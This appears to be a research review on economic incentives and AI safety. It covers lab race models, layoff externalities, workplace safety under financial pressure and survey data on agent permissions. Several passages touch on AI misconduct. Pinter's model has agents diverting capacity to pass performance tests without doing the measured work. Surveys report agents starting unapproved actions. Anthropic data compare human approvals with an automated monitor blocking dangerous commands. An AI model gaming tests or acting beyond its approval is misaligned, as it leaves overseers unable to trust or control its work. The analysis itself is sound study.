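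*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative figures for how much a race might speed up AI development. In its model, three labs start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three, while a commercial prize tends to go to whichever lab arrives earlier. In the model, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, set to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%.

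Two forces push the labs to race. A lab that speeds up gets the full benefit of its own earlier arrival, but the danger it adds threatens all three labs' stakes, so the lab counts only a third of that danger. This triples the weight of its ordinary impatience, from 0.25% a month to 0.75%. The second force, the prize, is much larger, since at the assumed racing speed each month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Removing the prize before the other force would close over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap.

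These numbers apply to a scenario, with the 18 months and the 75% taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the pull of the prize at whatever level makes labs devote half their computing power to research, so the prize has to explain everything that impatience and shared danger do not. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the prize's average contribution falls to 44%. The result on unilateral restraint depends less on these figures. When one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule.

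### From building AI to using it

A firm deciding whether its purchasing agent needs approval is setting permissions that it can usually change in an afternoon, whereas an AI developer that has raced ahead keeps its lead. In most markets for ordinary services, the first firm to arrive also doesn't win all the business, although it may keep many of its early customers if switching is troublesome.

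The larger difference is that the disaster in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* would ruin both firms, which is why pacing is possible. When a retailer's agent sends a false debt to collection, the customer suffers, but the retailer and its competitors carry on trading. In the model's terms, the hazard to the firms' own profits is close to zero, so racing is the only outcome. Deployers therefore have less reason than developers to restrain each other, and more of the pressure to be careful has to come from customers and courts.

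Some harms from deployment affect a whole industry. If a badly supervised agent empties customers' accounts at one bank, people may stop trusting agents at every bank. A careless bank in a market of ten would then bear perhaps a tenth of the damage to the industry's reputation while keeping everything it saved on review. The development models describe the same shared danger on a larger scale, and it gets worse as the number of firms grows. Their result on hidden capabilities also applies here, because banks can match each other's caution only if they can see it.

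### How people behave in a race

These models assume that firms correctly work out their best choice. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually choose in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other player.

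In each round, each of the two players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

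From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, even though the maximum risk greatly affects what they can expect to earn. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61.2 each when the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27.2 when it is 60% and 6.8 when it is 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting the data that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference (an effect size of 0.03 standard deviations). A player's general taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices either.

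When the maximum risk was 10%, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than in the other groups. The researchers added this group later, and more than two-thirds of its players came from South Africa, compared with under a quarter of the 60% group, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe in a roughly level race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The size of this effect is uncertain. The type of analysis planned beforehand, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives a figure of about 1.3, which is not quite statistically significant.

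The paper's title refers to another pattern, that players who lagged chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for it is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe rose by about a third for each step they were behind (p = 0.048). Without adjusting for the player's first-round choice, the estimate is no longer significant (p = 0.113). A simpler analysis, which does not separate cases by what the players had just done, gives weak evidence of the opposite, with players in front choosing Unsafe slightly more often, possibly because unsafe moves are how players get in front.

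Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show whether competition made anyone less careful than they would have been alone. The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, whereas a firm's unreviewed agent can harm other people. But the experiment gives some support to the idea that one competitor's carelessness leads others to be careless, which is how both firms end up at 7 in the two-firm game.

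### Automating beyond the firms' joint interest

Competing firms can harm each other through AI even when every system works perfectly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms that replace workers with AI. The workers are also customers, and those who lose their income spend less. A firm that automates a job keeps all the wages it saves, but in a market of N equal firms it bears only 1/N of the resulting loss in demand, and its competitors bear the rest.

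Their illustrative figures can be put in dollars. A worker earns $100 and the AI system that replaces them costs $30, so the firm saves $70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those laid off recover 30% of their lost income from new jobs or public support, so each lost job costs the industry $35 in sales. Some jobs are harder to automate, and the extra cost in this example rises steadily from zero for the easiest job to an invented figure of $100 for the hardest.

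| Number of firms | Lost sales that each firm counts, per job | Share of jobs automated | Gain in profit per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35.00 | 35% | $6.13 |
| 2 | $17.50 | 52.5% | $4.59 |
| 10 | $3.50 | 66.5% | $1.16 |
| Very many | Almost none | 70% | Almost none |

A monopolist automates 35% of jobs, the share that would also maximise the joint profits of any number of firms. With very many firms, the industry automates twice as much and gains almost nothing from automation. Firms foresee this but still automate up to the higher level, because doing so pays whatever the others do. For the same reason, a voluntary agreement to hold back would not last. Of the policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine, only a tax on each automated job, equal to the lost sales that the firm ignores, brings the share down to the joint optimum.

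The size of the effect depends on how much laid-off workers cut their spending and where. Few people spend half their income on the products of the industry that employs them, so that assumption is more natural for a whole economy, where there are very many firms and each takes almost none of the loss into account. The loss shrinks if new jobs appear quickly and disappears if workers recover all their income.

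The model covers harm from lost demand, so it doesn't show that firms run their AI systems carelessly. A firm could automate 70% of its jobs and still employ people to check every result. But a firm can also save wages by cutting reviewers, and if its carelessness harms all N firms, it bears only 1/N of that harm, as it does with lost demand.

### Can prices discipline the agents?

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026), a working paper by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, describes a market that itself restrains badly behaved agents. Market prices change what an agent has to give up when it misbehaves. Unlike the penalty in the two-firm game, this restraint doesn't require customers to leave a careless firm or a court to fine it.

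Each firm owns a fixed amount of AI capacity and hands control of it to an agent. The agent can use the capacity for the firm's work or divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without doing what the tests were meant to measure. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task, but the score is worth nothing to the owner. The owner knows this but cannot directly enforce how the agent uses the capacity. The agent diverts capacity until the gain in score from one more unit would no longer outweigh the loss in expected profit.

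When agents everywhere divert more capacity, less is left for useful work, and each remaining unit becomes more valuable. Firms also need fewer workers to use alongside that smaller capacity, so wages fall, which makes useful AI work more profitable. Both changes mean that firms lose more from further diversion. With Pinter's illustrative numbers, halving useful capacity raises the value of the next unit by about 59% if wages stay fixed, and by about 74% once wages adjust. Most of the restraint on diversion therefore comes from scarcity within the firm, and the rest comes from the labour market.

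Diversion also creates a shared risk that weakens the discipline prices provide. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that affects every firm becomes more likely, for example because agents damage systems that many firms rely on. Such a loss destroys part of every firm's income but does not change the agents' scores. An agent that expects the loss has less reason to work for profits that may vanish, so it diverts more, which makes the loss more likely.

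If the danger grows quickly enough with diversion, the economy can settle in two different states. In Pinter's example, the common loss would destroy 99% of output. Agents that expect little diversion also expect firms to keep about 86% of their profits on average, and they divert only 3% of capacity. If they expect a lot of diversion, they expect firms to keep about 2%, which makes useful work hardly worth doing, so they divert 87%. Both expectations prove correct. A third balance point, at 35%, is unstable because a small error in expectations would move the economy away from it. If the chance of a common loss did not depend on diversion, there would be only one outcome.

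In the model, owners can also pay for verification that makes the unauthorised task less rewarding. More verification at any one firm reduces diversion there. If all firms verify more, however, useful output and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and undoes part of the gain. Owners therefore do not necessarily buy too little verification. Under the model's assumptions, society would still gain if all firms moved a little of their spending from additional AI capacity to verification, because each firm ignores the danger its diverted capacity adds for the others.

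This mechanism works only if agents give weight to their firm's profit and respond to what their work is worth. An agent that pursued only its test score would ignore prices. The mechanism also protects only against agents that pursue something their owners do not want, and not against an agent that sends out the cheap, unchecked payment demands its owner asked for.

To estimate how strong the effects might be, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, for figures on an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms. Under their central answers, agents divert 1% to 6.6% of capacity, the yearly chance of a common loss is 0.1% to 1.3%, and there is only one equilibrium. The shared danger adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. But Pinter acknowledges that the low level of diversion is largely an input, because most of the answers directly stated how much agents would divert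 without the shared danger. The answers were also AI systems' judgments about how AI agents behave and were not based on measurements of any firm.

The language models also described less favourable scenarios, and in two of the 36 the chance of a common loss reached about 68% and 83%. Pinter could also produce the split between a good and a bad equilibrium by combining values within the ranges given in a single answer, although no language model proposed that combination.

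## Do firms under financial pressure take more risks with safety?

A firm that is short of money has a strong reason to spend less on safety, and it may be a long time before anyone notices. AI agents have no long accident record, but airlines, factories, mines, hospitals and nuclear power plants do, and researchers have used those records to test whether financial pressure makes firms less careful.

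The main difficulty is telling whether financial trouble causes accidents, because the two can occur together for other reasons. Incompetent managers may both lose money and neglect maintenance. Firms with a lot of heavy machinery have dangerous factories, and they also borrow a lot because machinery is good collateral. Accidents also cost money, so they can cause the financial trouble. Researchers have two main ways to deal with this. One is to compare the same firm in better and worse years, which removes the effect of anything permanent about it, such as consistently bad management. The other is to find an event that changed some firms' finances for reasons unrelated to safety, and compare those firms with similar ones that the event didn't affect.

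### Airlines with thin margins

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accidents of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin kept the cost of an accident from distorting the profit figure. The study also adjusted for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience and other operating conditions. An increase of 7.6 percentage points in the margin, one standard deviation, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

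The estimate is imprecise and just misses statistical significance at the 5% level. But when Rose compared each airline only with its own average, the effect became larger and more precise. Permanently bad management can't explain that result, since it would affect an airline's good and bad years alike.

The effect seems to come from the smaller airlines. At the largest ones, profits had no clear effect on accidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator, may supervise them more tightly. The roughly 980 accidents in her sample were too few to establish that the effect differed by size. The difference is clear in reports of less serious incidents, which are far more common. One extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and slightly more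 incidents at large ones. But airlines have some discretion over what they report as an incident, so these figures are less reliable than the accident counts.

In a study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, described by BYU, Madsen found that accidents were most likely when an airline's results were near its profit goal. At that point, a small saving could decide whether the airline reached the goal. The likelihood of an accident was 7% lower for each 10% deviation above or below the goal, so poorer airlines were not always the more dangerous ones.

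### Just reaching the forecast

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found a similar pattern among listed companies, whose profits stock-market analysts forecast. Missing a forecast can sharply lower a company's share price. eBay's fell 22% when the company missed its forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent, according to the two researchers' *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

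Caskey and Ozel matched profit forecasts with US injury records from 2002 to 2011. Their sample contained 35,350 yearly records from the workplaces of 868 firms (Metroforensics, 2017). At firms that met or just beat their forecast, about one worker in 24 was injured each year, compared with one in 27 at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably (OHS Insider). After adjustment for other differences, the first group's injury rate was 5% to 15% higher. The additional injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which managers can reduce without stopping production.

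Bad management is an unlikely explanation, because badly run firms should often miss their forecasts, and firms that missed had fewer injuries. The study's main weakness is that it measures pressure by how close a firm ends up to its forecast, which may happen for many reasons. For example, a rush of orders could increase both workloads and injuries without any manager trying to meet a target.

Analysts may also make firms safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at firms followed by more analysts, especially where internal governance was weak or few workers belonged to unions. The two findings are compatible, since analysts' attention may discourage neglect in general even if managers are tempted to cut corners when a forecast is just within reach.

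Gilje and Wittry found in *Is Public Equity Deadly?* that US coal mines became much less safe under the ownership of publicly listed companies, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. They attribute this partly to shareholders knowing less than managers about what happens in the mine, and partly to private owners' ties with the local community.

### Debt, cash and injuries

Debt creates a different kind of pressure, because interest payments use money that the firm could have spent on safety. Safety equipment, training and inspections cost money now and pay off slowly, so a firm short of cash may postpone them even when they would save money in the end. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) mentions a 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery that killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut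 costs, not to replace a worn valve.

Cohn and Wardlaw used 43,721 yearly injury records from the workplaces of 2,251 US firms between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation, about 22% of its assets, injuries at the same workplace were 5.6% higher the following year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%. Past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt. Cohn and Wardlaw still did not regard this as strong evidence of cause and effect, so they looked at three events that changed firms' cash flow:

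- In 2004 the US government let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. This gave companies with foreign profits more cash to spend in the US.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit dried up, and companies with a lot of debt falling due had trouble replacing it.
- Oil prices rose and fell sharply during the 2000s. This changed how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses.

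Across the three events, injuries fell where firms gained cash and rose where they lost it. A one-standard-deviation change in cash flow corresponded to changes in injuries of 8.7%, 11.9% and 8.4%. None of these results is conclusive alone. The credit crisis comparison used two groups of workplaces from different industries, and their injury rates were already following different trends before the crisis. The oil comparison covered 150 workplaces belonging to only 19 firms. But the three events were unrelated, so any other explanation would have to account for the same pattern in all of them.

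By contrast, an earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small and that it did not compare the same workplaces over time. The study also counted violations found by inspectors, but a firm can save on safety in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) supports Cohn and Wardlaw. It examined firms that had broken loan conditions, which gives lenders power to intervene, and found that the resulting pressure to cut costs made ordinary workers less safe.

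Firms can neglect safety when business is good as well as when they are short of money. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used short-term changes in world metal prices as an outside shock to US metal mines. A higher price gives a mine more cash, but it also increases the revenue the mine loses for each hour spent on safety instead of digging. Injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially when prices rose. Injuries fell when an event gave a mine more cash without making its output more valuable.

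### Patients in hospitals and nursing homes

In health care, customers bear much of the harm from neglect. Aghamolla, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2024), in *Merchants of Death*, studied US hospitals that lost access to cheap credit. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve began testing whether large banks could survive another one, and the tested banks became more cautious about lending to risky borrowers, including hospitals. The Federal Reserve chose which banks to test by size, so its choice did not depend on how well the hospitals treated patients.

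In a 2022 version of the paper, Aghamolla and colleagues compared hospitals that borrowed from tested banks with other hospitals between 2010 and 2016. The affected hospitals raised their revenue from patients by 5.7%, partly by filling each bed for eight more days a year, but the number of physicians did not rise in proportion. On five of six measures of care, such as how quickly heart-attack patients had a blocked artery opened, failures became 14% to 22% more common. Across all affected hospitals, there were 1,495 more readmissions and 859 more deaths from pneumonia a year.

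The hospitals admitted more people with mild conditions, so the estimates depend on how well the researchers adjusted for patients' health. But the results got worse, even though milder cases should have made them look better. The effects were also larger at hospitals that relied more on bank loans and held less cash, as one would expect if credit was the cause.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) examines US nursing homes bought by private-equity firms, which buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, to sell them at a profit. The data cover 4.2 million short-stay patients and about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017. Private-equity firms bought 1,674 of those homes. In a straightforward comparison, deaths during the stay or within 90 days after it rose by about 2% under private-equity ownership.

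But the nursing homes owned by private-equity firms had started to take in healthier patients, which could hide a decline in care. Gupta and colleagues therefore used patients' distance from the homes to estimate the effect of ownership. People tend to choose a home nearby, so some patients go to a private-equity home mainly because it is the closest. Distance was also unrelated to the health risks in patients' records. By this estimate, private-equity ownership increased deaths by 11%. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, while the homes' interest payments more than tripled.

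The estimate is 2% or 11%, depending on the method. The larger figure is right only if distance is also unrelated to health problems that the records miss. The researchers acknowledge that they did not fully account for how private-equity firms choose which homes to buy. Some patients did slightly better under the new owners. A buyout also changes a home's managers, strategy and debts at once, so the result can't be attributed to financial pressure alone.

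### When the profit motive improved safety

Private equity had the opposite effect on workers' safety in other industries. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, linked injury records to 244 listed US companies that private-equity firms had bought, and compared their workplaces with others of similar size in the same industry. Injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% relative to the comparison group from the four years before a buyout to the four years after it. Cohn says in Texas McCombs' *Workplace Injuries Decline After Private Equity Buyouts* that the researchers had expected injuries to rise.

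Government inspectors who arrived without warning also found fewer violations, which suggests that the drop in injuries wasn't just underreporting by the new owners. The companies also didn't reduce injuries just by closing dangerous sites, since most of the job cuts came at relatively safe ones. Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more information and monitored operations more closely. The owners gained too, since companies whose injuries fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, usually the most profitable way for private-equity firms to sell. As in the nursing homes, the buyers may have chosen companies that were about to improve anyway.

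The result is consistent with the evidence on debt, because injuries fell less after buyouts that involved more borrowing. Better management seems to have outweighed the effect of the additional debt. Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed, or whose accounts showed signs that managers had been pushing up reported profits. One possible explanation is that the buyout freed managers from quarterly targets, although Cohn and colleagues call this speculative. They also cite Bernstein and Sheen's finding that restaurants' health ratings improved after buyouts.

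Nuclear power offers a test of how competition affects safety. Around 2000, US utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on price in wholesale markets. The rest stayed with utilities whose prices the government regulated. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed in the two groups and found that it improved at the sold reactors. Emergency shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell, although such events are rare and the estimates are imprecise. These reactors also produced more electricity.

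Hausman's explanation is that a reactor is very cheap to run once built, so each day of an unplanned shutdown costs a competitive owner a lot of profit, while a regulated utility could pass more of its costs on to customers. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman adds that this incentive depends on a regulator willing to shut down unsafe plants, and that it might not hold for a plant about to close. The data also can't show whether the risk of a catastrophe changed. Because an owner's liability for a catastrophe is limited, profit alone gives it too little reason to prevent one.

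Lei and Tsai challenged the size of the improvement in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After correcting what they saw as errors in the data and methods of research on emergency shutdowns, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even Lei and Tsai's figures show no sign that competition made the reactors less safe.

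### What decides the direction?

The nuclear plants and the nursing homes differ most clearly in who paid for poor safety. A reactor's owner loses money every day the plant is shut. A nursing home gets about 75% of its revenue from the government, and the decline in quality came from the homes that relied most on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, tested more directly whether safety improves when employers bear more of the cost of injuries. Many US states made it illegal to dismiss workers for claiming compensation or reporting dangers, which made that cost harder to avoid. Injuries fell substantially, and the laws account for 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994.

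Making a firm pay for harm isn't always enough, because it also matters when the firm pays. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate very roughly that each injury costs a firm $99,000 through higher wages for dangerous work, lost production and other expenses, yet firms with more debt still had more injuries. The invented account-changes firm from earlier can illustrate why. If it bears 80% of the loss from errors, a $2 review saves it $2.40. But if the saving arrives a year later, and the firm is so short of cash that it needs a 25% return on anything it spends, the $2.40 is worth only $1.92 today, so the firm drops the review.

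Customers can punish a careless firm only if they can tell that it is careless. Savage observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it may be the most important part of their service, and attributes this to market failures. People choosing a nursing home hardly respond to published quality ratings. Competition may still help. Gupta and colleagues cite research by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that private-equity owners increased nurse staffing in homes that faced strong competition and reduced it in homes that faced little.

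When customers can't see the danger, a strong regulator can make up for the missing pressure from them. Hausman argues this about nuclear plants, and Rose suggests it about large airlines. But the quality of inspection varies. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that the US nuclear regulator tends to send its less experienced inspectors to the plants furthest from its regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised plant staff's scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points.

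Apart from the study of dismissal laws, this evidence comes from comparing industries that differ in many other ways, so it can't show how much each condition matters. Managers also have some choice over safety. Zhang (2025), in *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that chief executives with broad, transferable skills ran safer workplaces, and that the difference was greater at firms that were short of finance or faced intense competition.

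### Do the findings apply to AI agents?

How closely an AI agent resembles these cases depends on its job. An agent that can take a firm's online shop offline is like the reactor, because the firm loses sales as soon as the shop goes down. The debt collector's agent is more like the nursing home, because the firm loses little when false demands harm the people who receive them. Most office agents also have no equivalent of a nuclear inspector who could order the firm to switch them off.

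The link between cash and safety should also apply to AI, since firms pay reviewers immediately but many errors are discovered later. The lesson from the mines should apply too. If a firm's agent brings in more orders than its reviewers can approve, the firm loses sales with every delay, even if it has plenty of money to hire more reviewers.

The size of the effect may be very different for AI agents. In the workplace studies, a large change in a firm's finances typically moved injury rates by about 5% to 15%. Factories have many safeguards and usually cut them a little at a time, but a firm can remove human review from an AI agent by changing one setting. In the earlier example, removing review let through two and a half times as many errors.

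AI systems also change much faster than aircraft or factories. Cohn and Wardlaw found that debt affected injuries for at least two years. In that time, a firm may replace the model behind its agent more than once, which would change the error rate for reasons unrelated to the firm's finances. The closest parallel is a study by Bier, Joosten and colleagues for the US nuclear regulator, which examined US aviation and railways and British nuclear power after deregulation. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison, they found no widespread lapses in safety, and the long-term records of air and rail improved. But they warned that rapid changes in management, staffing and company structure could themselves be dangerous.

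Another difference is that one error in an AI system can affect many firms. A worn valve in one refinery doesn't wear out the valves in others, but thousands of firms may use the same AI model. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident every year. If the accidents have separate causes, there will be about ten in a decade. If they all come from one shared fault that hits every firm at once, there is a 99% chance of a decade with no accidents, although the expected number is still ten. The methods used to study airlines and factories would also miss much of this danger, because they filter out anything that affects all firms in the same year to isolate the effect of each firm's own finances.

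The lack of accident data may be easier to fix. US employers covered by the safety rules must log injuries, and an airline can hardly hide a crash. Even with about 980 accidents over thirty years, Rose could not say for certain whether large and small airlines differed. For AI agents, researchers would need to know how many tasks the agents performed, how many went wrong and each firm's financial position. A firm could collect much of this cheaply because software can record every action. It could also choose at random which low-risk tasks a person reviews and count the errors that get through, an experiment that would be too dangerous with the guards on a steel press. But other people would learn from the results only if the firm published them, and a firm that found it had been checking too little would have good reason not to.

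## How much autonomy are firms granting now, and what has gone wrong?

AI developers hold some of the data that outside researchers lack, because they host the models that their customers' agents run on. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, reports statistics from millions of interactions with Anthropic's Claude models. The data come from two sources. Records from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code for programmers, cover whole working sessions. Records from the company's public API, which other firms use to build Claude models into their own products, cover a much wider range of work but only one tool call at a time.

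### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median stayed near 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this was because many new users changed the mix of work, and because people returning from the holidays swapped hobby projects for narrower tasks at their jobs. If the second explanation is right, some of the longest runs were hobby projects rather than work for firms.

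The increase in running time was steady and did not jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic infers that users were gaining trust and trying more ambitious tasks, and that the models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. This fits Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is a choice separate from capability. Running time is a rough measure of autonomy, though, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner.

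Approval settings measure autonomy more directly. At the time, Claude Code asked by default before each action, but users could let everything run without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

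That conclusion is uncertain for two reasons. The approval data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day and may have trusted the agent more from the start. Interruptions are also a poor measure of safety checking. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

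Anthropic had a Claude model classify about a million tool calls made through its public API. About 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is probably too high, because the model sometimes detected a person where there was none, although some customers may also review work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, where approving every step takes longer.

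Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Programmers can usually test an agent's work before they release it, so these figures may not be a good guide to how firms will supervise agents in finance or law.

### What firms say they allow

Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by Illumio, a company that sells security software. In the survey, 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. About three in ten would let an agent change a production environment, the live systems a business depends on, without anyone checking its work.

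The 70% figure doesn't show that firms went too far, because it counts a company that lets an agent reset passwords the same as one that lets it rebuild a payment system. Either company may also have relaxed its rules because the agent had proved reliable. The 62% figure is more worrying, because those firms admit to doing things in the wrong order. Three-quarters of the organisations also had at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. In about a quarter, an agent had started an action that nobody had approved.

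Only a quarter of respondents named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, making it the least common choice. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, says that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that "no one wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful". Firms plan to tighten permissions once they understand the agent better, but seldom do. A firm loses little by limiting permissions when the task is fixed, as it was for the mail assistant, but more when it is still finding out what its agent is good for, since each limit may block something useful.

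Other surveys suggest that firms don't know how much access they have granted. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a poll of 202 IT and security leaders for the security company Cequence, in which 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to make sure. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), published by the security vendor Netskope, found that agents could write to email systems at 40% of organisations and to code repositories at 25%. At 8%, they could change the systems that control who can log in to what. The report also found that 91% of organisations learned what an agent had done only afterwards.

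All of these companies sell protection against the problems they describe, but one vendor's figures suggest more caution. In a Darktrace survey, only 14% of security professionals let AI act independently in their security operations, while 70% required human approval. This result and Illumio's could both be true, because Illumio asked whether AI had gained any authority in the past year, while Darktrace asked how much it had in one department. The closest to an independent check is a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, cited by Anthropic, which found that agents in production tended to be simple and supervised by people. However, it is older than the other surveys, and this market can change a lot in a year.

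### Do managers push for more?

These surveys don't show why firms relaxed their rules. The best evidence of pressure from management comes from software development. Employees quoted in the Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) said Amazon set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely. Gizmodo reported that Amazon also steered staff towards Kiro, its own coding agent, and away from rival products that many engineers preferred.

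A target for using AI doesn't require developers to leave it unsupervised, since a developer who approves every one of Kiro's actions counts towards the 80% just as much as one who approves none. But the managers who set such targets usually want more output too, and review limits output. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that companies have been pushing engineers to produce more code with AI, often without proper oversight. An Amazon engineer told her that some people relied on AI so heavily that they no longer reviewed the code at all.

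Firms that measure only how much code they ship may overlook the time spent fixing AI output. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code-review software, told Nolan that an increase in output is very easy to measure, but its later consequences are not. Nolan also cites a 2025 survey by the software company Fastly, in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior engineers.

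### When approval becomes automatic

In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Instead of users approving each action, an automated check reviews the actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky. Larger business customers at first had to opt in. In an update dated October 22, Anthropic said the new default would reach most of its other Claude apps the following week.

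The change makes commercial sense because the agent can work for hours without waiting for anyone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business users who adopted the new mode shipped about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. Keen users may have adopted it first, so the mode may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the economic theory predicts that a firm that neglects safety will remove human approval and get more work done.

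Anthropic argues that users' approval was worth little, since they approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they seem to have paid more attention when there was more to judge.

To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Each tester had to approve or reject one clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check. Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one side stopped, and the other figures in this table are calculated from those by subtraction.

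| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands. People were not much use as a backup, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed.

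Anthropic's data would change the result of the review rule. If the clerk in the earlier account-changes example caught 13.6% of errors instead of 60%, each $2 review would save society only 68 cents, so dropping the review would be right for society as well as for the firm.

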